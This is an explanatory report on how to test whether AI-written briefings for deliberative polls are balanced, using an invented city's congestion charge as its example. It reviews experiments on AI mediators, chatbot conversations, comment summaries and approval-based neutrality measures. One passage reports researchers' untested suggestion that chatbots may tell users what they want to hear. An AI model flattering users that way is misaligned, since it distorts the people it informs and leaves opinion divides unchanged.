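The city might have 200 people at its deliberative poll, about the same as the 175 in Pennsylvania. If it gave each version to 100 of them and adjusted for their first ratings, assuming a correlation of 0.8 with their later ratings, the 90% interval would extend about 3.5 points on either side of the result, so even a measured difference of zero would fail a 2-point test. The smallest margin that such a trial could meet with 80% power is about 6 points, close to the 7-point effect of a one-sided message. The trial could therefore rule out a slant about as strong as that of a one-sided message, but not a moderate one.

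Testing the participants themselves causes further problems. If they give their final ratings after the discussion, members of the same group will have influenced one another, so their answers will provide less information than those of the same number of separate readers. With groups of 12 and a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, the trial would need about 55% more people, or nearly 1,500 per version instead of 960. The groups would also mix people who had read different versions, so arguments from one version would reach readers of the other.

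Recruiting separate readers before the event is better because the staff can still correct the text. Few cities can find 1,920 residents to read a two-page document. A national online panel could supply that many readers, but most would not know the local streets or bus routes, and they might react to the local arguments differently from residents. Cities considering the same kind of charge could share the cost of testing a common text, but each would still have to check the paragraphs about its own roads by other means.

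A city that can afford only a small trial should publish the estimated difference with its interval and say how large a slant the trial could have missed. With 200 readers, for example, it might report: "We found a difference of 1 point, and it could be anywhere from 2.5 points against the charge to 4.5 points in favour." If it described the same data as "no significant difference", most people would think the briefing had passed.

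## Experiments with AI inside the deliberation

Participants in a deliberative poll read the briefing and then discuss the issue with one another, which could correct a slant in the text or spread it. A trial in which people read the briefing without discussing it cannot show which. Researchers have used AI in live discussions to mediate between participants and to supply missing arguments. They have also used it to summarise thousands of public opinions, and staff might draw on such summaries when writing a briefing. None of these experiments compared an AI-written briefing with a human one, but several measured how fairly the AI treated different views.

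### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

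Each member of a group, usually of five people, first writes a short private paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts many candidate statements of what the group has in common. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how they would rank the statements, and software counts the predicted rankings as votes. Participants then rank the top statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements and chooses among them in the same way.

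To compare the AI with people, Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator, trained them and offered them a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the AI would beat a professional.

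Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, the two questions most closely related to balance. The paper's summary reports higher "perceived fairness" for the AI. This may refer to a different question, on which the judges rated the AI's statements less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

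The researchers also measured how much weight the minority received. They used embeddings to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, the same as its average share of the group. After participants wrote criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, so the minority evidently gained from being able to object. However, a position on this line shows only which way a text leans, and a statement could be in the right place and still omit the minority's best reason.

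Weighting arguments by their number of supporters would also be a poor rule for a briefing. If 70% of the invented city's residents favoured the congestion charge, the opponents' case would get less than a third of the document. The Habermas Machine summarises what a group already thinks, whereas a briefing should contain good arguments that most participants have never considered. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system does not inform participants at all.

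Groups became less divided after using the AI mediator. The larger side's lead over the smaller side grew by about eight percentage points, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. The majority gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

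Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population. Opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine issues. For example, support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. To test whether a slant in the AI had caused these shifts, the researchers checked whether groups moved further towards agreeing with a position when more of their statements favoured it. They found no significant link and argued that bias was not the cause. But the check covered only about 125 group discussions and could have missed a modest effect.

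Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The election's counting rule also determines whose views matter. Researchers working on an earlier version tried rules ranging from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. An organiser could publish such a rule and let people object to it, which is harder with a model's unexplained choice of words.

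Critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two objections. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of goal, training data and counting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had responded to a similar worry in 2024 that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement. The objection is stronger for a briefing. Everyone in the city might endorse "We need a fair and effective transport policy", but that gives them no reason to vote for or against the charge.

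### Comparing AI conversations with past polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether talking to a model changes opinions in the same way as taking part in a deliberative poll. It uses 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics were about how AI chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting.

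The study recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each of them one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade participants. The instructions encouraged participants to explore their own views, as they might with a curious friend. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

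About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in support for each proposal with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too, and the association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such association among people who had talked about travel, so using a chatbot does not alone explain the result.

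An association across 65 proposals does not show that the models were fair on any one of them. A model could follow the polls on most energy questions and still move opinion the wrong way on nuclear power. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated the conversations differently, for instance finding GPT-5 less enjoyable than the other models.

The polls and the conversations differed more in what they did to disagreement:

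| Change on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |

The partisan gap grew by 0.03, which could easily be chance, so the conversations left it roughly unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They had planned to examine the spread of opinions, but its increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The evidence that AI conversations failed to bring the parties together is therefore stronger than the evidence that they drove people apart.

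Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, which a stranger with opposing views is less likely to do. They did not test this explanation. A printed briefing is the same for every reader, so it cannot be adapted to please each one. But if the city added a chatbot to answer questions about the congestion charge, a supporter and an opponent could form different impressions of the same two-page briefing.

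### Whether a poll can be the standard

Researchers who measure an AI's influence on opinion need a way to tell good influence from bad. Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polls because people can accept the process even if they disagree about what the result should be. A Republican and a Democrat may want opposite results on a wealth tax, for example, but both may accept a deliberative poll as a fair way to find out what informed people would choose. Participants also hear facts and objections they would otherwise miss, and those who change their minds do so mainly because they heard reasons they accept.

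The argument depends on the polls being fair, and a fair poll needs a balanced briefing. If a climate poll's briefing gave too much weight to the case for wind power, participants might move too far towards wind. A model with the same slant would then match the poll, while a more even-handed model would appear to have the wrong effect. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into a briefing and that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere".

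The errors about mail ballots in the Pennsylvania briefing show how this could happen. If the lab had kept the data on that proposal and someone had used them as a standard, a model that described the law correctly might have scored worse than one that repeated the errors. The four polls in DeliberationBench do not include the Pennsylvania one, and there is no particular reason to think their briefings contained similar mistakes. But a match between a model and a poll does not by itself show that the poll's briefing was balanced.

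Checking the old briefings independently would reduce the circularity. Researchers could verify the factual claims, ask supporters and opponents to look for missing arguments, and keep only the proposals whose briefings passed. Hewitt and colleagues also recommend examining large differences one by one, because a model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did. They do not want developers to train models to reproduce poll results.

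Old results also go out of date as the facts change, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. The invented city has no earlier poll on the congestion charge, and a poll from another city would reflect different roads and bus routes. The staff cannot use their own poll either, because they need the briefing before they can hold it.

### Summaries of what the public has said

Organisers often consult the public before they write a briefing, and a model can summarise the responses within minutes. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a test of such summaries called DeliberationBank. They asked 300 Americans for a written opinion on each of ten questions, for a total of 3,000 opinions. Five models produced 750 summaries from samples of these opinions, which varied in size. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and then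 rated a summary on how well it represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it seemed for making policy.

General-purpose AI judges were poor at predicting these ratings, so the researchers trained a small model on the ratings. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge. They then used it to grade summaries by 18 models. The overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the neutrality scores varied even less. Switching models would therefore make little difference to how neutral a summary was, at least by this measure.

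The summaries tended to represent people with minority views less well than others. Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They counted people as a minority if they thought most Americans would disagree with them, or if a statistical program picked out their answers as unusual, including for giving unusual reasons for a common position. One person, for example, supported tariffs because they might restart conversations about race. All the models represented people who expected disagreement less well than other people, and most models also did worse with people whose answers were unusual.

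| Question | Gap for people who thought they were in a minority | Gap for statistically unusual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| How AI has changed lives | about 0.02 | 0.04 |

The gaps are small in absolute terms, but the largest is about the same as the difference in overall score between the best and worst models. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 or 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps. The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%. People who felt alone in their opinion often expressed it hesitantly, while those with the most unusual reasons mostly did not realise that their reasons were unusual.

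Neither definition refers to the side with fewer supporters, so the study does not show that summaries favour the more popular side of a policy. A one-page summary of 1,000 opinions also has to leave most of them out, and dropping the rarest may be reasonable in a summary of public opinion.

Omitting rare arguments is a serious fault in a briefing, since a rare argument may be a good one. Suppose 1,000 residents comment on the congestion charge, and one nurse explains that the last bus to the hospital leaves before the night shift starts. If the staff's model summarises the comments and then drafts the two columns from its summary, the summary may omit the nurse's point. The draft could still have four well-written arguments on each side, and a reviewer who saw only the summary and the draft could not know what was missing.

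The usual checks on AI summaries would not catch the omission. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which examines how American agencies could use AI to analyse public comments, criticises current evaluations for testing whether a model labels each comment's stance correctly but not whether its list of themes preserves the variety of arguments. The model could correctly label the nurse as "against" and still leave out her reason.

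One possible remedy is to follow Zhu and colleagues, who ran the program for finding unusual answers separately on supporters, opponents and people with neutral views, and took the most unusual 10% from each group. From 1,000 comments, the city would get a reading list of about 100, with both sides represented, which one person could read in an afternoon. The form could also ask residents whether they think most people disagree with them, since the program would miss nearly all the residents who think so.

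The staff should not fill gaps by asking a model to imagine what residents would say. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones, and reports that 60% of the AI's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's. Only 0.8% of the AI's claims drew on experience. In the real comments, businesses wrote mostly about costs, unions about safety and law firms about the agency's legal powers. No single group covered the full range of concerns, so the city needs to hear from several.

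### Adding missing arguments during the discussion

An AI could still introduce an argument during the discussion if the briefing left it out. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tried this in the Netherlands in 2026 with two climate policies, compulsory energy improvements to homes and more offshore wind power. They built profiles of typical viewpoints from a national survey of more than 12,000 people. During a discussion, the AI identified a viewpoint nobody had expressed, described a person who might hold it, and presented that person's arguments with evidence from a prepared collection of documents. For comparison, another version of the AI summarised what the group agreed on and suggested compromises.

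Sixteen master's students took part, in four groups of four. Each group discussed one policy with each version of the AI, for 15 minutes at a time. Xia and colleagues looked for group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way move further that way after talking. With the AI that added missing viewpoints, fewer students did this, and most groups' average opinions became more moderate. With the AI that sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they had started from. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members initially opposed the policy.

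The students' ratings suggest a reason. They rated the first version 5.17 and the second 3.98 for their effect on the range of arguments. The ratings for reducing pressure to conform were closer, at 4.50 and 3.86. If people polarise partly because they hear more arguments for one side, adding arguments for the other should reduce polarisation, and summarising the group's agreement could increase it.

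In a group of four, one person who changes their answer by two points moves the average by half a point. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive. No group talked without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether seeking common ground made polarisation worse than an ordinary discussion would have. Deliberative polls mix people with different views in each group, which should already reduce polarisation.

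An AI that always supplies what is missing could also introduce an imbalance. If 70% of the participants in the city's poll supported the congestion charge, most groups would lean in favour, so the AI would argue mostly against the charge across the whole event, even if each addition was fair to the group that heard it. It might also offer a weak claim just because nobody had mentioned it. The city could avoid much of this by using the same technique earlier to compare the draft briefing with residents' letters. Staff could then check any missing arguments and print them for everyone.

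AI moderators can affect a result even when they are not supposed to argue for anything. In the experiments reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having the AI and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although measures of who took part showed no improvement. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and because there were nine charities, the largest shift may partly reflect chance. Still, the results give organisers a reason to measure how opinions change as well as how people feel about the discussion.

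Other kinds of help seem to have less effect on opinion. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. The other person had a better opinion of the conversation, but neither changed their position on the policy. AI facilitation can also improve decisions that have a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 56.5% of groups with AI help chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of those without it. This is little evidence about fairness to two sides of a policy, because a vote on the congestion charge has no correct answer.

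### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly given some deliberating groups an AI-written briefing and others a human-written one. The closest is *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which tested how people prepare for a discussion. The researchers assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three kinds of preparation and then put them into 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short, neutral primer on a policy. For the next seven minutes, some answered questions from an AI about what they knew and how an opponent might think, others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

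The groups that had prepared with the AI scored higher on a standard scheme for rating justification and respect in discussions. About 62% scored above the median group that had watched the video. The gain was larger in groups with both supporters and opponents, and the researchers found none in groups where everyone leaned the same way. The same language model led the reflection and scored the discussions, although people checked a sample of 108 messages. Flechtner (2026) also argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that such scores measure how participants talk, which may differ from how well they reason together.

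The AI did not seem to steer people. Participants changed their opinions in the same direction and by similar amounts in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. Those who had talked to the AI made more of that change before the discussion began. But Li and colleagues first asked for opinions after everyone had read the primer, and every group read the same text on its policy, so the experiment did not measure the primer's effect.

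Researchers could run the missing trial by using this design with two versions of a briefing instead of the three kinds of preparation. The result could differ from that of a trial in which people read the briefings alone, because discussion may repair an omission. Suppose 5% of the city's residents live just outside the zone, and the AI's version leaves out the traffic that drivers might divert onto their streets. A random group of 12 would have a 54% chance of including none of those residents (0.95¹²), and so nobody who knew about the problem from their own street. Researchers could record which arguments came up to see how often the groups filled the gap and whether it affected their final opinions.

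Organisers could already run such a trial on Stanford's online platform, which *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes. The platform lets many rooms of 5 to 12 people deliberate at the same time with automated moderation. Organisers who use it already assign people at random to deliberate or to serve as controls. They could also randomly assign rooms to different briefings, as long as the moderation stayed the same. Farrar and colleagues worried about giving anyone a worse briefing, but this would be less of a concern if supporters, opponents and a fact-checker had approved both versions beforehand.

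The main obstacle is sample size. On the assumptions used earlier for participants who discuss in groups of 12, an equivalence test with a 2-point margin would require about 125 groups for each version. The 2021 climate and energy poll had 962 participants in 104 groups. If its organisers had split the groups between two briefings, they could have tested for a margin of about 3.4 points. Several organisers would have to pool their events to test for a smaller margin.

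Simulated citizens are not yet an adequate substitute for real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a 2017 poll in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built AI agents from the survey records of real participants, gave them summaries of the issue and had them debate in groups of six. The agents matched neither the participants' initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed. Flechtner reports related problems in 1,980 simulated discussions on topics from citizens' assemblies. The AI groups began with about a third as much diversity as human groups, and their views moved further apart as they talked, whereas people's views usually move closer together.

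## Approval ratings from readers on both sides

A small city can show a draft briefing to a few hundred residents and ask whether they approve of it, even if it cannot organise 250 discussion groups to compare two briefings. If supporters of the congestion charge approve and opponents don't, the staff have a reason to recheck the opponents' column. Researchers have collected such ratings for thousands of AI-written political texts. In the largest study, they also worked out which pattern of ratings should count as neutral.

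### Maximum equal approval

Stray's standard, maximum equal approval, requires the two sides' approval to be high as well as equal. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this standard into a two-step procedure. The first step is to discard any text if another has higher approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining texts form the Pareto frontier, where switching from one text to another can raise one side's approval only by lowering the other's. The second step is to choose the text on the frontier with the smallest approval gap, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores.

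Suppose the city tests three versions of its briefing, with these invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff's draft | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| The draft with a con case rewritten by opponents | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| A vague version that makes no strong claims | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The first step eliminates the vague version because both sides prefer the rewritten one, even though the vague version has the smallest gap. The staff's draft stays in because supporters like it best. The rewritten version has the smaller gap of the remaining two, so it is chosen. A fourth version might have scored 0.72 with both sides, but the procedure can only choose among texts someone has written and tested.

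The argument for this standard comes partly from conflict mediation, where a neutral party is useful because both sides trust it. Stray and colleagues also draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose fair rules as if they did not know their own position in society. Someone who did not know whether they would support or oppose the charge would want both sides' approval to count equally. Under this standard, the opponents' approval would carry half the weight even if 70% of the city favoured the charge.

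### What 7,434 readers approved of

The study covered 20 issues on which Americans disagree mainly about values, such as abortion, carbon taxes and school vouchers. For each issue, the researchers adapted ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were default answers from different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one with a paragraph for each side.

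Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and then read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 corresponds to "agree" and 0.5 to "neither agree nor disagree", so an average of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of readers approved. The last column of the table shows how often each answer had the smallest gap among those on the frontier.

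| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best-balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
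| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two GPT-5.4 answers without an assigned side, because the same model wrote both. Giving each side a paragraph raised conservatives' approval by 0.08 and lowered liberals' by 0.03. The gap between the two sides' approval was as small for Grok's default answers as for the balanced ones, but both sides liked Grok's answers less, and Grok's answers reached the frontier on only 5% of issues.

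The other four models' default answers got higher approval from liberals on average, but on school vouchers and hate speech, most of the defaults got higher approval from the conservative side. Answers to emotionally or politically charged questions also got lower approval than answers to neutral ones, which is another reason for the city's staff to word their requests plainly.

Readers gave their highest scores to answers that argued their own side. Approval of the balanced answers was less than 10% lower on average, but it was 26% lower among conservatives on abortion and 14% lower among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Some readers reject any text that includes the other side. One complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

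Stray and colleagues attribute the large drops to this kind of objection. They argue that the balanced answers were not biased, because each gave one paragraph to each side. But that only shows that both sides got equal space, and one paragraph can be much weaker than another of the same length. So if opponents disapproved of the city's briefing, the staff should read their comments before concluding that they just didn't want to hear from the supporters.

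The averages are more reliable than the score of any one text. Each of the 1,600 answers had about 19 readers, or nine or ten on each side of an evenly divided issue. A city testing a single briefing needs many more readers. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 supporters and 100 opponents would give a margin of error of about 0.08 on the gap between the two groups' average scores. The city would need about 620 readers on each side to show with an equivalence test that the gap was smaller than 0.05.

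### How the balanced answers differ from a briefing

This study is the closest evidence available on how people would rate a briefing that argues both for and against a policy, because people on both sides read the same two-sided text. GPT-5.4 wrote the two one-sided answers, shortened them into paragraphs of equal length, and added a brief opening and a closing paragraph about the trade-offs. The researchers put the case for the policy first in half of the answers, so neither side benefited from the order.

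The balanced answers could be no longer than 150 words. The two columns of the congestion briefing are about as short, but they come with a page of background, and participants in Pennsylvania received 60 pages. Readers do not expect a complete case from a paragraph that gives two or three reasons, but they may be annoyed if a full briefing leaves out their main argument. A longer text also gives them more sentences to object to. Approval could therefore be lower for a real briefing, or the gap wider.

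The issues were also familiar. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about abortion, so they can tell when their side's best argument is missing. Few residents of the invented city would know all the arguments about a new road charge. The researchers also asked people to imagine that an AI had answered somebody's question. People may expect more evidence from a document a city gives participants in an official consultation than from a chatbot's reply.

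### Asking about slant or representation

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied which political side readers thought an answer favoured, a narrower question than whether they approved of it. They showed people pairs of answers on 30 political topics without naming the models that wrote them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements of 24 models, and both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

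In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that readers saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers on 18 of the 30 topics. They thought OpenAI's models leaned four times as far as Google's, which were among the few they rated about neutral. In one answer, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

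Democrats as a group noticed the lean in the models of seven of the eight companies, even though some of them presumably liked the answers that leaned their way. This makes the question useful for a briefing. Opponents of the congestion charge might call the briefing slanted whatever it contained, so the staff would have stronger evidence of a fault if supporters also said it favoured the charge.

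A text can score well on a test for slant while saying little for either side. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers see their own views in a text. They asked 1,208 Americans, "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" For each of three questions from a set of 60, participants wrote their own opinion, rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5, and voted on other participants' statements. Software then grouped people who had voted similarly, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint.

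An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it rate the answer at least 4 on average. The OvertonScore, named after the "Overton window" of opinions that a society regards as reasonable, is the share of viewpoints covered. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the most popular (held by 61% of people) and one held by 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and would give the same answer 0.66.

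The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so even the best of them left most viewpoints out. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. The scores for individual questions are rough because only about 60 people considered each question. A viewpoint held by 5% of them depended on the ratings of about three people.

On the political questions, OpenAI's o4-mini represented the most viewpoints, although Westwood and colleagues' readers had ranked it the second most slanted model. Across the seven models in both studies, those that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41, but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with so few models. Still, Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: a generic centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views.

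The three questions would tell the city different things about its briefing:

| Question to residents | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of this briefing? | Both sides accept the text as a whole | Faults that neither side notices |
| Which side does it favour? | Readers see no lean | Weak or vague cases on both sides |
| How well does it represent your view? | Readers find their own position in it | Unfair treatment of other people's positions |

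Adding viewpoints can raise the OvertonScore but never lower it, even if the additions make the text tedious or nobody believes them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring validity, the share of a text's viewpoints that people actually hold or consider defensible. Suppose residents hold five views on the congestion charge, and the briefing contains six views, four of which match theirs. The briefing covers 80% of the residents' views (4/5), but its validity is 67% (4/6). The two unmatched views could be padding or good arguments that residents have not thought of yet, so staff should check them before deleting them.

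An AI judge can't reliably replace asking residents whether a briefing represents them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the same person's ratings of the other seven answers was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.70. The researchers report a correlation of 0.88 between model rankings based on human and predicted ratings, but they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. On the political questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest predicted score of the eight models but ranked seventh in people's actual ratings.

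### Faults that high approval can hide

Readers may approve of a briefing that contains errors or leaves out arguments they have never heard. In Pennsylvania, 96% of participants found such a briefing valuable.

Asking readers whether a text is fair does not solve this problem. In Stray and colleagues' study, readers who saw an answer that argued only for their own side agreed that it was fair about as often as readers who saw the balanced answer; the difference was at most 2%. People evidently don't rate a text as much less fair when it leaves out the other side. The city therefore has to look at each side's ratings separately, because a briefing that ignored the opponents could still get high fairness ratings from the supporters.

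Asking readers to rate several qualities of a text adds less information when the ratings are strongly correlated. The researchers asked readers to rate five statements about each answer, including that it was fair, summarised the issue well and included their view. The ratings were all positively correlated, most of them strongly, which suggests that they largely reflect one general attitude to the text. A high rating for summarising the issue is therefore weak evidence that the summary was complete.

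Readers might also approve of a briefing because it is bland, even though one that called every claim complex would give participants little to discuss. When Westwood and colleagues told models to be neutral, the answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and readers considered them less biased and of higher quality. Some of that improvement may have come from better arguments, since one of the neutral answers gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty.

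Stray and colleagues collected readers' comments, which a language model sorted by the reasons given. Among readers who liked a balanced answer, 88% praised its respectful, neutral tone and 72% its clarity, while 13% mentioned factual accuracy and 3% evidence. The answers had little room for evidence, which may partly explain these figures. Still, a polite and readable briefing could get high approval ratings even if its claims were poorly supported.

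The maximum equal approval procedure gives some protection against blandness, because a vague text loses to any version that both sides like better. This works only if the staff test such a version, since a bland draft will win if all the drafts they compare are bland.

Complaints of false balance were rare. Readers gave balanced answers very low ratings in only 4% of readings, and about a tenth of those readers complained of false balance. The issues were about values, so this result does not show how readers would react if one column relied on a false claim.

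### Whether approval encourages accuracy

Stray and colleagues expect their standard to encourage accuracy because readers should disapprove of weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other. If the congestion briefing exaggerated how much faster buses would become, opponents would object and approve of it less, so a more accurate version would do better by the standard. In support, the researchers cite a study in which political motives helped crowdsourced fact-checking.

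They have not tested this hypothesis. They did not compare accurate texts with inaccurate ones, and they leave the effect on accuracy to future work. Somebody could test it by randomly giving readers the same briefing with or without a known error, then checking whether the error lowered approval among readers on the side it harmed.

The result would probably depend on what readers know. An opponent who has read the traffic studies could spot an exaggerated claim about buses, but most residents have not read them. Some errors also suit both sides. If both sides believed the charge would raise £20 million a year when the real figure was £5 million, supporters might like the larger figure because it would pay for more buses, and opponents might like it because it made the charge look more expensive. Correcting it could lower approval on both sides. As with experiments on opinion, the staff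 should check the facts first.

### Who counts as a side

Party is a poor guide to people's views on many issues, so Democrats and Republicans may not represent the two sides when they rate a briefing. Most participants in Stray and colleagues' study took a mixture of liberal and conservative positions on the four issues they saw. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty only loosely followed the liberal-conservative divide. A congestion charge may divide people more by where they live and how they travel than by party. The city should therefore define the sides by asking residents whether they support the charge.

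Even then, people on the same side may have very different reasons. Shop owners and night-shift workers might both oppose the charge, and if there were many more shop owners, a high average rating among opponents could hide the night-shift workers' disapproval of the briefing. The staff could report approval separately for each main reason readers gave, but they would need enough readers in each group.

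Stray and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing which positions a text includes. If the text has room for k positions and the population has n people, any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views should be represented. With 1,000 residents and room for four positions, a group would need at least 250 members. The 50 residents (5%) who live just outside the congestion zone would be guaranteed a place only if the text had room for at least 20 positions. They acknowledge that the rule represents people rather than ideas, so it could exclude a good argument that few people have made.

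Another difficulty is that the approval gap leaves out the opinions of undecided residents. Participants in the study had to choose one of two positions, but many people have no settled view of a new local proposal, and a deliberative poll is especially useful to them. The city could ask them which side the briefing favours and publish their answers alongside the gap.

### Telling readers that AI wrote the text

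Ratings may also change if readers learn that AI wrote a briefing. Palmer and Spirling (2024) had people judge arguments about American politics, some written by crowd workers and some by a language model. The model's arguments did at least about as well as the human ones when the judges did not know who had written them, but the judges preferred the human arguments when they knew.

Later studies suggest that the effect is small when people do not compare texts side by side. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income that was either favourable or two-sided. Half of the readers also saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in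 the policy, but did not significantly affect support for it. The drop in accuracy ratings was not significantly different for the two-sided article, so balance did not appear to reduce the note's effect.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference to that increase or to how accurate readers rated the messages. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 points less to 1 point more. Older readers reacted worse to the AI label, by about 3 points.

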